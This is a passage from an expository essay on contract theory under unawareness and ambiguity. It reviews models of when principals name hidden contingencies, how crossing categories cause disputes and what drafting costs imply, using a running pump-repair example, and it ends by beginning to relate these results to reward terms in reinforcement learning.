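The left side is the incentive gain. A named contingency can serve as evidence of effort, which lets the principal pay less to induce it. The right side is the participation loss, since an agent that knows about the contingency wants compensation for it.

In one of Auster's examples, a payment of *C* gives the agent a utility of 2√*C*, effort lowers it by 1, and refusing the contract gives a utility of 5. The contingency the agent knows about has probability 0.65 with effort and 0.5 without. The hidden contingency has probability 0.5 without effort.

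If the principal stays silent, the agent needs an average utility of 6 from its pay. Effort changes the known contingency's probability by 0.15, so the utilities in the two outcomes the agent foresees must differ by 1/0.15, or 6.67. They are therefore 8.33 and 1.67, which requires payments of 17.36 and 0.69. The agent expects to receive 11.53, but the principal expects to pay less because it pays nothing if the hidden contingency occurs.

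| What happens | Pay under silence | Pay if named, *h* = 0.05 | Pay if named, *h* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the known contingency | 17.36 | 9.38 | 13.92 |
| Neither | 0.69 | 9.16 | 8.80 |
| Both | 0 | 5.29 | 6.46 |
| Only the hidden contingency | 0 | 2.60 | 0.58 |
| Principal's expected cost | 10.95 if *h* = 0.05; 8.07 if *h* = 0.3 | 9.05 | 9.81 |

When *h* is 0.05, the hidden contingency is ten times as likely without effort as with it. This makes it strong evidence of a lack of effort, so modest differences in pay are enough to motivate the agent, who then bears little risk. Disclosure cuts the principal's expected cost from 10.95 to 9.05, barely above the fixed wage of 9 that would be enough if the principal could see effort. When *h* is 0.3, the evidence is weaker, and silence lets the principal avoid paying on 30% of jobs. The expected cost is then 8.07 with silence and 9.81 with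 disclosure. Silence becomes cheaper than disclosure once *h* rises above about 0.19.

Auster proves that such a threshold exists for every hidden contingency, and that it lies below the contingency's probability without effort. The contingencies worth naming are therefore rare under effort and highly informative about it. An informative contingency may still not be worth naming. If effort raised the hidden contingency's probability from 0.5 to 0.95, naming it would again bring the cost to 9.05, but leaving it unnamed would cost only 0.58, because the principal would hardly ever have to pay. When the principal can observe effort, or wants only low effort, it has no incentive problem and gains nothing from naming contingencies.

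All this depends on some outcomes revealing the hidden contingency, so that the principal can set the reward for them to zero. Auster also considers a project that can only succeed or fail, where naming a contingency reveals no new outcome and can weaken incentives. Suppose a project succeeds only if neither of two problems occurs. Effort cuts the chance of the first from 50% to 20%, while the second occurs half the time whatever the agent does. An agent that knows only about the first problem thinks effort raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%. The true figures are 25% and 40%. Naming the second problem halves the apparent effect of effort, so the reward for success, measured in utility, has to be twice as large.

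### Whether suspicion or competition brings silence to an end

An agent might protect itself by asking why the principal chose these terms. Auster calls a contract justifiable if it would also maximise the principal's profit under the agent's own beliefs. The silent contract usually passes this test, because a principal who foresaw only the outcomes the agent foresees would offer the same terms for those outcomes. It fails only if the agent believes that the principal would lose money or would do better by inducing low effort. This can happen when the agent is unaware of a very profitable outcome and cannot see how the principal could afford the pay.

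The assumption that contingencies are independent matters here. If a hidden contingency tends to accompany one of the foreseen outcomes, the principal gains by promising more in that outcome, because it will have to keep the promise less often. The agent cannot explain such a promise and may become suspicious. If the principal avoids such promises, being suspicious does little to protect the agent.

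Competition between principals leads them to disclose more. In Auster's model, several fully aware principals bid for one agent. At any given level of awareness, bidding drives their profits to zero, so one of them can gain by naming a hidden contingency. The agent then notices that the rival contracts pay nothing if that contingency occurs, and accepts the contract from the principal that named it. The only symmetric equilibrium has a fully aware agent and zero profits. If the agent rejects every contract it cannot justify, a small number of principals can all keep a contingency hidden and still profit, because they cannot raise pay further without appearing to lose money. With enough principals, each one's share of the profit is so small that naming the contingency is more profitable.

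Competition does not always have this effect. Auster mentions a model by Gabaix and Laibson in which firms compete intensely but still hide the price of extras. Customers who learn about the extras avoid them and keep the low basic price, which firms can offer because other customers mistakenly pay for the extras. A firm that educates a rival's customers therefore gives them no reason to switch.

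### Vague terms and the odds behind them

In insurance, the customer owns the thing at risk, so naming a danger also makes going without cover look worse. *Framing contingencies in contracts* (Zhao, 2011) studies a buyer who cannot list every danger but suspects she has missed some. She understands a phrase such as "other calamities" and gives it some weight. Zhao calls a contract vague if it leaves her unaware of some contingency. He applies a stricter test for exploitation, which is whether the contract gives her lower true expected utility than refusing it would.

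Zhao proves that the principal's best contract is vague if and only if it is exploitative. A fully aware buyer uses the true probabilities, so she never accepts an exploitative contract. If the principal's best contract did not exploit her, she would also accept it with every contingency named. The principal would then lose nothing by naming them all, and Zhao assumes that it would do so.

The result holds only if naming a distinction costs nothing and makes the agent understand it. If a factory cannot get its contractor to understand hidden faults, it may have to pay 60 for every running pump, which is very generous and leaves the contractor unaware of those faults.

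*Unawareness and Contracts* (Zhao, 2010), an earlier and fuller account, gives a numerical example. A house is worth 2, or 1 after a fire or a flood. Fire, flood and no calamity are equally likely, and the buyer's utility is the logarithm of her wealth. She has not thought of floods, but she gives fire and no calamity their correct weights of 1/3 each and gives unnamed calamities a weight α. If the insurer names the flood, she uses the true odds and the insurer's expected profit is 0.073. The table shows the insurer's profit from the best vague contract.

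| Buyer's weight α on unnamed calamities | Probability she gives them | Profit from a vague contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% | 0.204 |
| 0.16 | 19% | 0.073 |
| 0.25 | 27% | 0.058 |
| 0.33 | 33% | 0.073 |
| 0.50 | 43% | 0.138 |

The insurer names the flood when α, the weight the buyer gives to unnamed calamities, lies between 0.1596 and 1/3. If the weight is lower, the insurer can offer terrible terms for those calamities without putting her off. If it is higher, the insurer can sell her excessive cover at a high price. Within the range, she mainly undervalues insurance, so the insurer gains by correcting her mistake. Suspecting roughly the right amount of unnamed risk therefore protects her, even if she can't identify the dangers she has missed.

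Zhao finds no such safe range for a contractor whose work a fire might destroy. Unless the contractor's estimate is exactly right, the employer does better to write "force majeure" (events outside either party's control) than to name fire. A contractor that refuses the job has the same wealth whether or not there is a fire, so it will accept a contract that also leaves it equally well off either way at the same price, whatever odds it has in mind. The employer can start from that contract and gain by betting against the contractor's mistake. An insurer cannot do this as easily, because a homeowner who underestimates floods also overestimates how well she would do without insurance.

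Auster and Zhao both assume that naming a contingency teaches the agent its probability. Filiz-Ozbay (2011) drops this assumption in *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory*. In her model, an insurance buyer who reads about a new danger has to work out its probability from the offer. The buyer keeps the relative probabilities of the dangers she already knew about and assumes that the insurer is not making a loss.

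This lets an insurer exploit a buyer by telling her more. In one example, a good worth 1,000 suffers damage of 100 with probability 0.99 and damage of 900 with probability 0.01. The buyer knows only about the smaller damage. If the insurer stays silent, it sells her full cover for 100 and makes an expected profit of 1. If it mentions the larger damage and she assigns it probability 0.99, she will pay 895.96 for full cover. The insurer's expected payout is 108, so its expected profit is 787.96.

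A more suspicious buyer would ask why the insurer had told her. By her own odds, the insurer makes 3.96 from this offer and could have made 99 by saying nothing. Filiz-Ozbay adds a requirement that the offer be the most profitable one the insurer could make, given the buyer's beliefs, which rules out this equilibrium. But there is always an equilibrium that meets the requirement in which the insurer reveals nothing, and in some cases there is none in which it reveals everything.

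A clause that excludes anything not mentioned gives the buyer no warning, according to Filiz-Ozbay. If the contract covers every danger she has in mind, she thinks the clause excludes nothing. The pump clause "sound repair: 20; anything else: nothing" has the same weakness. It is clear to a contractor who knows about hidden faults, but one who doesn't may take "anything else" to mean only a pump that has stopped. Courts can punish insurers for concealment, but it is difficult to prove that an insurer left the danger out on purpose.

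Competition encourages disclosure in this model too, though less reliably than in Auster's. Full disclosure at zero profit is always one equilibrium. Competing insurers are certain to reveal something if some hidden damage would leave the buyer at least as badly off as she currently expects to be without insurance. In some situations, however, incomplete contracts can persist under competition.

### Agents who overlook their own options

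The missing distinction can also concern what the agent might do. Von Thadden and Zhao (2012), in *Incentives for Unaware Agents*, consider an employee who puts in a certain level of effort out of habit and has never thought of putting in more or less. An engineer, for example, may always prefer a technical solution to a marketing one.

Explaining the options has the opposite effects from those in Auster's model. It makes the job easier to accept, because the employee no longer has to follow an unsuitable habit. It also creates an incentive problem, because an employee who knows that she could do less needs a reason not to. The employer therefore stays silent and pays a fixed wage if habitual effort is close enough to the ideal, and explains the options if it is far too low or far too high. In one of von Thadden and Zhao's numerical examples, silence is best when habitual effort is between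 0.18 and 0.64, while a fully aware employee on the best incentive contract would supply effort of 0.23.

For a factory, then, explaining faults and explaining shortcuts are separate decisions. A contractor that always works carefully, and has never thought of doing otherwise, would accept a flat fee of 6. If the factory told the contractor that it could skip the effort, the factory would have to offer the bonus of 20 for a sound repair, at an expected cost of 10. Even without an explanation, offering the bonus may lead the contractor to realize that it could skip the effort.

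Keeping quiet about employees' options becomes less attractive to the employer as more employees learn them. An employer that cannot tell aware employees from unaware ones may offer one contract with a fixed wage and another with incentives, but aware employees are tempted to take the fixed wage and work less. Von Thadden and Zhao show that the employer leaves unaware employees uninformed if the share of aware ones is below some threshold, and explains the options to everyone if it is above. They suggest that an organisation could switch quite suddenly from relying on habits to paying for performance, and that finance may have done so in the late 1980s and 1990s.

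### Distinctions that only the agent knows

Often the agent is the expert. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who has not thought of every cost level a supplier might have. The buyer could be a government ordering a new weapon system or a professor having her house remodelled. Before the buyer offers a menu of quantities and prices, the supplier can tell her about further possible costs. She then reconsiders which costs are possible and why this supplier chose to tell her.

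If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, every supplier with such costs tells her, because otherwise the menu would contain nothing worth accepting. If she has overlooked only low costs, no supplier tells her, because a low-cost supplier earns more under terms meant for suppliers with higher costs, and the others would look worse by comparison if she knew.

When there are three possible costs and the buyer has overlooked the highest, the two cheaper kinds of supplier also gain by mentioning it, because they then look better by comparison. With more than three possible costs, they may prefer not to mention the highest, because the buyer might conclude that she is probably dealing with an expensive supplier and leave out the contract that would have suited a cheaper one.

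A factory should therefore expect its contractor to mention corroded housings that take twice as long to open, but not a new tool that halves the work. Asking the contractor for its list of outcomes is still worthwhile, but the omissions will tend to favour the contractor. Francetich and Schipper describe a remedy proposed by Herweg and Schmidt, in which a neutral arbitrator deals with design flaws that nobody described in advance. This requires that someone can verify the flaws afterwards, but studies of real procurement find that the parties often still disagree at that stage.

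### What profits the principal and what is fair to the agent

In these models, the principal has no reason to explain a distinction for the agent's sake. It can benefit from explaining one when that hurts the agent, or from leaving one unexplained when an explanation would help the agent.

In Auster's example, the agent accepts a job that it thinks will give it a utility of 5. If the principal doesn't mention a hidden contingency that has probability *h*, the agent's true utility is 6(1 − *h*) − 1, which is 4.7 when *h* is 0.05 and 3.2 when *h* is 0.3. The principal explains the contingency in the first case but not in the second, even though silence harms the agent much more in the second.

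The pump contractor, by contrast, can lose from an honest explanation. It nets 4 per job under the benchmark contract, but 36, 24 or 18 under the contracts for a contractor that has not had the explanation. The contractor knows what it is accepting under the benchmark contract and does better than it would by refusing, so the contract does not exploit it. But a contractor that foresaw the lower payoff might prefer not to learn about hidden faults.

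Both sides gain from the explanation if the effort is worth between 10 and 42 to the factory and the alternative is constant pay. The factory would otherwise settle for careless work and pay nothing for effort, leaving the contractor with zero. The explanation lets the factory afford the benchmark contract, under which the contractor nets 4.

Von Thadden and Zhao argue that silence about an employee's own options is harmless. Their employee knows what her habitual effort costs her, so she correctly judges that accepting the contract is as good for her as refusing it. Since an explanation would leave her no better off and would cost the employer money, they see no need for a public authority to step in. This argument depends on aware employees earning no surplus. In the pump case, an aware contractor does earn a surplus, because payments cannot fall below zero. The contractor with careful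 habits nets nothing from its flat fee of 6, and would net 4 if it knew that it could do less. Silence therefore leaves it 4 worse off, even though it is not misled about its pay.

Whether the agent receives what it thought it was accepting is therefore a separate question from how the parties divide the gains, and informing the agent can leave it with less. A principal that wants to avoid exploiting the agent should explain every distinction that affects the agent's pay, and how likely each case is, even when silence would be cheaper. If the pay is the same in each case, the agent can misjudge the distinction without misjudging its pay.

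### The cost of writing and proving distinctions

After explaining a distinction, the factory still has to write it into the contract and later prove which side of it a job falls on. Legal scholars call the costs of foreseeing and drafting "front-end costs" and the costs of gathering evidence later "back-end costs". Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025), in *Contractibility Design*, show that these two kinds of costs have very different effects on how many distinctions a contract should make.

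The agent can choose any action on a continuous scale and has private knowledge of its tastes or productivity. The principal designs a system of evidence as well as a contract. The principal can prove a breach if the agent's action leaves evidence that the promised action could never have left. The principal pays front-end costs for every pair of actions its system can separate, whether or not anyone ever takes them, and back-end costs only for the action the agent takes.

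With front-end costs, however small, the best contract includes only a finite number of levels. We can see why by considering adding a level *z* between two neighbouring levels *a* and *b* that are a distance *t* apart.

- The gain: the new level affects only a narrow group of agents, whose share is at most proportional to *t*. Each was already close to its ideal action, so moving it to *z* gains at most an amount proportional to *t*². The total gain is of order *t*³.
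- The cost: the system must now separate every action between *a* and *z* from every action between *z* and *b*. The number of such pairs is proportional to (*z* − *a*)(*b* − *z*), which is of order *t*² if *z* is near the middle.

Adding the new level gains at most *M t* (*z* − *a*)(*b* − *z*) and costs at least *g* (*z* − *a*)(*b* − *z*), where *g* is the lowest cost of separating a pair and *M* depends on how sharply the value of an action curves and on how agents vary. The new level is not worth adding if *t* is less than *g*/*M*. A scale of limited length can hold only a limited number of levels spaced this way.

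In earlier theories, each clause often had a fixed cost, so an infinitely detailed contract was infinitely expensive. In Corrao and colleagues' model, complete detail has a finite cost, but the principal still does better by leaving some detail out.

If the only contracting costs are back-end costs, the costs of proving what the agent did, then the best contract has infinitely many levels except in trivial cases. The cost of proving an action depends on that action, not on how many other levels the contract lists, so it works like an extra production cost attached to the action. The principal may steer agents towards actions that are cheaper to prove, but it has no reason to merge levels.

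Corrao and colleagues apply this to a purchaser who pays contractors for effort. The best number of effort levels is always within one of

1 + β²/(12 α κ),

where κ is the drafting cost per pair, β measures how quickly extra effort becomes more costly, and α measures how much contractors differ in productivity. With α and β equal to 1 and κ equal to 1/32, the contract has four levels: none, one third, two thirds and full effort. Halving the drafting cost raises the number to six or seven. Neither the value of effort to the purchaser nor the cost of proof appears in the formula, although both affect the payments. This may help explain why even billion-dollar contracts use phrases such as "best efforts".

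Because agents in this model understand every clause, the model shows why a contract may be coarse even when both parties make fine distinctions. With a coarse agent, the principal also has to pay for explanation, much of it up front. Von Thadden and Zhao note that this cost can range from zero, for an agent that only needs to read a description to notice what it had overlooked, to infinity, for an agent that no training can change.

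The pump example also has both one-off and repeated costs. Suppose drafting the clause and training the contractor cost 180 once, and opening a pump costs 20. The factory needs to open a pump only if it runs, which happens after 70% of careful jobs, so inspections cost an average of 14 per job. Compared with constant pay, the benchmark contract saves 32 per job on the contractor's pay, or 18 after paying for inspections, so the factory recovers the 180 after ten jobs.

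The factory can do better by inspecting at random. If it opens a quarter of the running pumps and pays 80 whenever it finds a sound repair, the risk-neutral contractor has the same incentive as before and the expected pay is still 10. Inspections now cost 3.5 per job, and the factory recovers its outlay after seven jobs. The factory must be able to pay 80 at once, and the contractor must trust that the pumps are chosen at random. Opening stopped pumps would raise inspection costs without reducing pay, so the factory should leave the difference between outcomes 3 and 4 out of the contract.

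## Contracts when the two parties' categories cross

In every contract so far, the contractor's categories were groups of outcomes that the factory could tell apart, so the factory could always restate a payment in the contractor's terms. It may be unable to do so when the two partitions cross, as they do if the factory records only whether the pump runs and the contractor sorts jobs by workmanship:

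| | Looks careful to the contractor | Looks careless to the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Factory records "works" | 1. Sound repair | 2. Works, hidden fault |
| Factory records "stops" | 3. Stops, careful work | 4. Stops, damage |

A contract can then contain a term that both parties accept but apply to different events. Suppose it promises a bonus for "a good repair", which the factory takes to mean a running pump and the contractor takes to mean careful work. They agree about outcomes 1 and 4 but not outcomes 2 and 3, which together make up 40% of jobs done with effort and 60% of jobs done without it. After outcome 3, the contractor will claim a bonus that the factory does not think it owes. After outcome 2, the factory will pay for work that the contractor considers poor. Nobody will complain, but the contractor will get a misleading idea of how to earn the bonus.

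In *Seven types of ambiguity*, Quiggin (2023) quotes Joseph Halpern's remark that one expression may represent different sets for different people. Quiggin notes that two parties whose representations of the world are incompatible in this way may later disagree about which state has occurred, and so about what the contract requires.

### The finest partition coarser than both

Some payments avoid the problem because they do not vary within anyone's categories. To find them, we need the common coarsening of the two partitions, which is the finest partition that is coarser than both. The procedure is short:

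1. List the states.
2. Link any two states that the factory puts in the same category.
3. Link any two states that the contractor puts in the same category.
4. Put two states in the same common category whenever a chain of links connects them.

In the pump case, the factory groups outcome 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the contractor groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The chain 1–2–4–3 connects all four outcomes, so the common coarsening has a single category.

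If a payment is constant within each party's categories, it cannot change across any link in a chain, so it is constant on each common category. Conversely, each party's categories lie entirely inside the common ones, so both parties take a payment that is constant on the common categories at face value, whatever their reading rules. Any other payment varies inside a category of at least one party, and that party's valuation then depends on its reading rule. For the pump, only flat pay avoids this dependence, but it gives the contractor no reason to make an effort.

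When one partition is coarser than the other, their common coarsening is the coarser one. This is why paying the same for every running pump was safe when the contractor's categories were "works" and "stops".

Economists call the common coarsening the meet of the two partitions (some mathematicians order partitions the other way and call it the join). The meet also determines what two people can have common knowledge of. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* explains, Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with different information have common knowledge of an event exactly when the event contains the whole common category in which the true state lies.

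Suppose the two pump partitions describe what each party can observe, and the repair is sound. The factory sees a running pump and the contractor sees careful work, so both can rule out damage (outcome 4). But the factory can't rule out outcome 2, in which the contractor would see careless work and be unable to rule out damage, so the factory can't be sure that the contractor has ruled it out. The contractor can't be sure about the factory either, because the contractor can't rule out outcome 3, in which the factory would be unable to rule out damage.

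A shared test can break some of these links. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three diners can each see whether the others' faces are messy, but not their own, so chains connect all eight possible states. If the cook always speaks up when at least one face is messy, everyone knows from the cook's silence that all three are clean, and that state becomes a category of its own. Similarly, if the pump job had a fifth outcome in which the contractor never turned up, both parties would distinguish it from the other four. The contract could then safely pay for turning up, though still not for a good repair.

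### What it costs to pay for a running pump

Clear wording does not solve the problem. Suppose the contract pays 60 if the pump runs, and the contractor understands this exactly. The contractor still calculates its expected pay from how likely its job is to look careful or careless and what each kind of job has paid on average.

In the contractor's record of jobs done with effort, five in seven careful-looking jobs left the pump running, as did two in three careless-looking ones. The contractor therefore values a careful-looking job at 42.9 and a careless-looking one at 40. Effort raises the chance of a careful-looking job from 0.4 to 0.7, so the contractor perceives a gain from effort of 0.3 × (42.9 − 40), or about 0.86, while the true gain is 6.

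Each unit of pay for a running pump adds only 1/70 to the perceived gain. To raise that gain to 6, the factory has to pay 420, at an expected cost of 294 per job. Motivating a contractor that thought in terms of running and stopped pumps would have cost 42.

Even a bonus of 420 only motivates a contractor that already works hard. A contractor with a record of shirking has found that half of its careful-looking jobs leave the pump running, compared with two-thirds of its careless-looking ones, because so many of its pumps run with hidden faults. It concludes that effort would lower its pay by 5% of the bonus, so a larger bonus discourages effort even more.

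Other reading rules give very different results at a payment of 60:

| Reading rule | Value of a careful-looking job | Value of a careless-looking job | Perceived gain from effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, after jobs with effort | 42.9 | 40 | 0.86 |
| Averaging, after jobs without effort | 30 | 40 | −3 |
| Equal weights on the outcomes in each category | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Caution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
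| Familiar instance | 60 | 0 | 18 |

The contractor in the last row pictures careful work as a sound repair and careless work as damage, so it treats a bonus for a running pump as a bonus for care. A payment of 20 is enough to motivate it, at an expected cost of 14. It also predicts its average pay correctly, because effort makes a running pump and a careful-looking job equally likely. But effort raises its average pay by only 2 and costs it 6, so it would stop making the effort if it compared its actual pay with and without effort.

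Workmanship is better evidence of effort than a running pump is, with a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, against 7/6, so poor categories do not explain the high cost of the averaging contractor. If the factory can verify workmanship, it can pay 20 for every careful-looking job. The perceived gain from effort is then exactly 6 under every reading rule, and the expected cost is 14, a third of the cost of motivating a contractor that shares the factory's own two categories. A contractor whose categories differ from the factory's may therefore be cheaper to employ, if the factory can base pay on the contractor's categories.

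Paying only for jobs that look careful and also leave the pump running saves nothing more. An averaging contractor with a record of effort would need a bonus of 28 for such jobs, which again costs 14. One with a record of shirking would need 40, which costs 20.

### Terms that the parties may dispute

The calculation above assumed that the parties would agree afterwards about what the contract required. *A matter of interpretation* (Grant, Kline and Quiggin, 2012) drops this assumption. In its model, two parties write a contract in a shared language of tests, with clauses of the form "if this test is satisfied, do one thing; otherwise, do another". Each party then judges for itself whether the tests are satisfied.

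A test is conclusive for a party if, whenever she judges that it is satisfied, she is sure the other party will agree. Suppose the contractor calls a repair careful only if the seal is new and the housing is clean, while the factory requires only a new seal. "Careful" is conclusive for the contractor, whose standard is stricter, but not for the factory, because the contractor might object to a dirty housing. "Not careful" is conclusive for the factory, since a repair without a new seal fails both standards. Grant and colleagues state the general rule that if a test is conclusive for one party, its negation is conclusive for the other.

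A test is unambiguous if it is conclusive for both parties. When categories cross, a term such as "a good repair" may be conclusive for neither. The factory cannot infer from a running pump that the contractor will approve of the work, nor can the contractor infer from careful work that the factory will find the pump running.

From the conclusive tests, Grant and colleagues work out which states are open to dispute. If party *i* believes that the state is *s*, the other party may believe that it is any state in

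*D*ᵢ(*s*) = {*s*′ : every test that is conclusive for *i* and satisfied at *s* is also satisfied at *s*′}.

Let *E*(*s*) be the smallest event that contains *s* and that an unambiguous test can describe. These events form a partition, and each set of disputable states lies inside one of them. A contract is unambiguous if it requires the same action throughout each *E*(*s*). The parties will then agree about what to do even if they disagree about which state occurred. The partition therefore serves the same purpose as the common coarsening, although it depends on which judgements each party expects the other to share.

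To value a contract that is open to dispute, Grant and colleagues suppose that a dispute becomes a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Each can then count only on the less favourable reading. If *t*(*s*) is what the contract provides in state *s* and *u* is its value to the party, the party values the contract in that state at

(1 − ε) *u*(*t*(*s*)) + ε min *u*(*t*(*s*′)),

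where the minimum covers all the disputable states *s*′. The weight ε measures the party's aversion to ambiguity.

In the "good repair" example, if ε = ½, the formula implies that a contractor that fears it might get nothing values the bonus for careful work at half its face value, so it needs a bonus of 40 instead of 20. Effort satisfies each reading 70% of the time, so the factory's expected cost doubles from 14 to 28 whichever reading prevails.

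### When fixed damages are better than finer terms

Grant and colleagues apply the theory to a supplier who may be unable to deliver materials to a builder on time. A late delivery may cost the builder nothing if rain would have stopped construction anyway, but a great deal at a crucial point in the project. Damages that vary with the builder's loss would share the risk better, but the parties may disagree about what counts as a loss and how to value it. Alternatively, the contract can specify liquidated damages, a fixed sum for any failure to deliver.

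Suppose damages are 100 if the delay holds up the work and nothing if rain would have stopped it anyway. If each party gives all the weight to the reading that is worse for it, the supplier assumes it will pay 100 after any failure, and the builder assumes it will receive nothing. Both therefore prefer a fixed payment of 50.

The theorem extends this to parties who are less extreme. It assumes that both are risk-averse, that they always agree on whether the supplier has failed to deliver, and that either party might mistake any state with a failure for any other. If both parties put enough weight on the worst reading, every efficient contract sets fixed damages. The proof shows that a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*) is enough, where *a* and *b* are the highest and lowest values that an extra unit of money could have for either party after a failure. Since *a* is larger than *b*, this threshold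 is always above one half. Fixed damages may also suit some parties below it, but if aversion to ambiguity is low enough, the parties accept terms they might dispute in order to share risk.

The result depends on the parties not treating disagreement as an ordinary risk. Grant and colleagues also consider parties who list every pair of states the two might perceive, agree on the probabilities, and have the same attitude to risk. Fixed damages are then never efficient if a failure leaves either party better off in some states than in others, because payments that vary with the state would spread the risk better. Firms that have been through many disputes may be able to estimate how disputes end, which would weaken the argument from ambiguity for them. Such firms might still choose fixed damages because proving the true loss is expensive, a simpler reason that the legal scholars Goetz and Scott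 gave in 1977.

The damages model assumes that no one needs an incentive to work. Fixed damages can settle what happens if a contractor fails to turn up, but they don't make the contractor more careful on the job.

### Descriptions left imprecise on purpose

Suzuki (2020), in *Efficiently Imprecise Contracts*, takes a more favourable view of unclear terms. In his model, a service is a set of specific actions. The principal can name actions one by one or use a broader concept with several possible meanings, and every term adds to the cost of writing the contract. If the principal rejects the agent's service, a court enforces the contract, choosing the reading with the greatest joint gain among those the text allows.

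Suppose an elementary school advertises "a teaching position". This could mean only giving lectures and exams, or it could include meeting parents. If the meetings are worth more than they cost, a court would interpret the job as including them. The teacher foresees this and holds the meetings, so the school has no reason to pay for a clause about them. If the meetings are not worth their cost, the school can ask only for lectures and exams. It does not have to prohibit meetings, because the teacher does not want to do unpaid work.

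Suzuki shows that a contract can contain both kinds of imprecision, unmentioned actions and words open to interpretation, however small the cost of writing, as long as there is one. If that cost is low enough, the agent still provides the best possible service. When it is high, the result can be worse, because the principal may save words by using a broad concept that asks for too much.

Fixing the meaning of every concept in advance never improves efficiency in this model, because the court's reading of a given text is at least as good for the parties as any fixed reading. For example, a definition of "teaching position" that suits a university may not suit an elementary school. Suzuki concedes that fixed definitions could save the court some effort, but they would also force principals to write more.

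Grant and colleagues find that parties may give up useful terms to avoid disputes, while Suzuki's parties leave terms open without harm. The results differ because Suzuki's principal and agent both foresee how the court will read the contract. The court also knows each service's value and cost, and can verify what the agent did. The pump case does not meet these conditions, because effort is hidden and a contractor that sorts jobs by workmanship may not foresee a ruling based on whether the pump runs. Leaving terms open is therefore reasonable for a familiar service whose performance a court can check, but risky when the parties' categories cross.

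### Remedies and their costs

The factory should first try to restate the pay in the contractor's terms. A bonus of 20 for careful-looking work costs 14 per job, but someone has to check the workmanship. If opening a pump costs 20, as before, the factory can open a quarter of all pumps at random and pay 80 whenever the work looks careful. Inspections then cost 5 per job, for a total of 19. The factory has to inspect stopped pumps too, because careful work earns the bonus whether or not the pump runs. Two in every seven bonuses will go to jobs that left the pump stopped.

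The inspector also has to learn the contractor's standard and apply it consistently. The factory can't leave the judgment to the contractor, which would have an incentive to call all of its work careful. A named test that tracks the contractor's category could serve as a proxy.

If the factory cannot pay on workmanship, it can define its own term by examples, such as photographs of past jobs marked "bonus" or "no bonus". The examples should come from cases where the two readings differ. A sound repair marked "bonus" fits both readings, so the contractor cannot tell from it which one the factory means. If a pump that runs with a hidden fault is marked "bonus", the contractor can infer that the bonus depends on whether the pump runs.

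The number of examples can grow quickly, since ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 kinds of job. People who sort jobs differently may also draw different lessons from the same few examples. Suzuki shows that adding a specific duty to a broad concept can change how a court reads the concept, but that adding enough duties to remove all doubt is rarely worthwhile.

Examples may teach the contractor what the term means without changing how it estimates its pay. If it knows the bonus is for running pumps but still estimates its pay by workmanship, it will need the payment of 420. If the examples also lead it to estimate how effort affects the chance of a running pump, a payment of 60 is enough and the expected cost falls to 42.

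Using only coarse terms that both parties share avoids disputes and misreadings. For the pump this means a flat fee, so the factory gives up whatever the effort was worth to it. Other contracts can use more shared terms. Grant, Kline and Quiggin (2011), in an earlier version of their paper, observe that parties may choose a standard contract whose terms precedent has settled, even if a variation could have made both better off. This makes sense when the possible gain is small compared with the cost of a dispute.

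The last remedy is to appoint an interpreter who opens the pump and decides whether the repair was good. The interpreter charges a fee, and a ruling motivates effort only if the contractor can predict it. Suppose the interpreter adopts the factory's reading in half of the jobs and the contractor's in the rest. The contractor then earns the bonus on 70% of jobs done with effort and 50% of jobs done without it. If the contractor knows these rates from past rulings, a bonus of 30 is enough to motivate effort, at an expected cost of 21 plus the interpreter's fee.

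A contractor without such a record may still give extra weight to an unfavourable ruling. In *Contracting under uncertainty*, Grant, Kline and Quiggin (2018) extend their theory to a principal and an agent who may disagree about which terms apply, and analyse how the best way to resolve disputes depends on both parties' attitudes to ambiguity. A procedure that works with one contractor may therefore be wrong for another. Publishing past rulings would help new contractors predict future rulings, and the factory could do this at little cost if it hires often.

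## What carries over to reward terms for learned systems

The pump contractor reads a contract, estimates what it will pay and decides whether to sign. A learned system may do none of these things, so a developer cannot assume that a result about contractors holds for reward terms.

Most reward terms belong to reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system improves by trial and error. At each step the system is in a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes policy-based methods, which adjust the policy directly, from value-based methods, which estimate the future reward from a situation or action and derive a policy from those estimates. In *Foundations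 of Large Language Models* (2025), the situation for a language model is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). A second network, called a reward model, rates the response. Researchers call the situation a "state", but it comes before the action, whereas the states in a contract describe how things turn out.

### Training scores and text

A developer can use a reward term as a training score, or write it as an instruction, rubric or specification that the system reads before it acts. The system never reads a training score. Instead, an algorithm uses the score to adjust the system's parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Some terms are used in both ways, but for different systems. For example, a grading model may read a rubric and produce scores that train another system, which is never given the rubric. The wording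 then has to be clear to the grader.

| Assumption in the contract models | Training score | Text that the system reads |
|---|---|---|
| The agent compares the contract with refusing it | Does not hold | A system may decline a request, but not because the pay is too low |
| The agent estimates what each action will earn | Does not hold; training selects behaviour by the scores it received | The system may reason about the text, but need not maximise anything the text promises |
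| Payments cost the principal money | Does not hold | Does not hold |
| The principal can explain a missing distinction | Only indirectly, through the examples and inputs | Holds, if the system can apply the explanation |
| The two parties may apply a term to different cases | Holds for the developer and the grader | Holds for the developer and the system |

A training score therefore has no participation constraint. Exploitation, in the sense used for contracts, cannot occur either, because the system never accepted an offer. There is also no reason to search for the cheapest payments. A bonus of 420 was very expensive for the factory, but a developer can write 420 into a score without paying anything. Limited liability also doesn't constrain the design of a one-step task, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change how the actions compare.

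The results on crossing categories carry over better to text. As with a contractor, if a developer and a system understand "a good repair" differently, examples they would both judge the same way will not reveal the difference.

### Why training responds to averages

Suppose a developer trains a coding system to clear old files from a disk. Deleting an unused file scores 1, deleting somebody's only copy of a document scores −5, and leaving a file alone scores 0. Nine in ten old files are unused. The system's policy treats all old files as one category, so it must delete both kinds with the same probability.

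Write *f*(*s*) for the frequency of situation *s*, *r*(*s*, *a*) for the score of action *a* in that situation, and π(*a* | *k*) for the probability that the policy takes action *a* in category *k*. The expected score is

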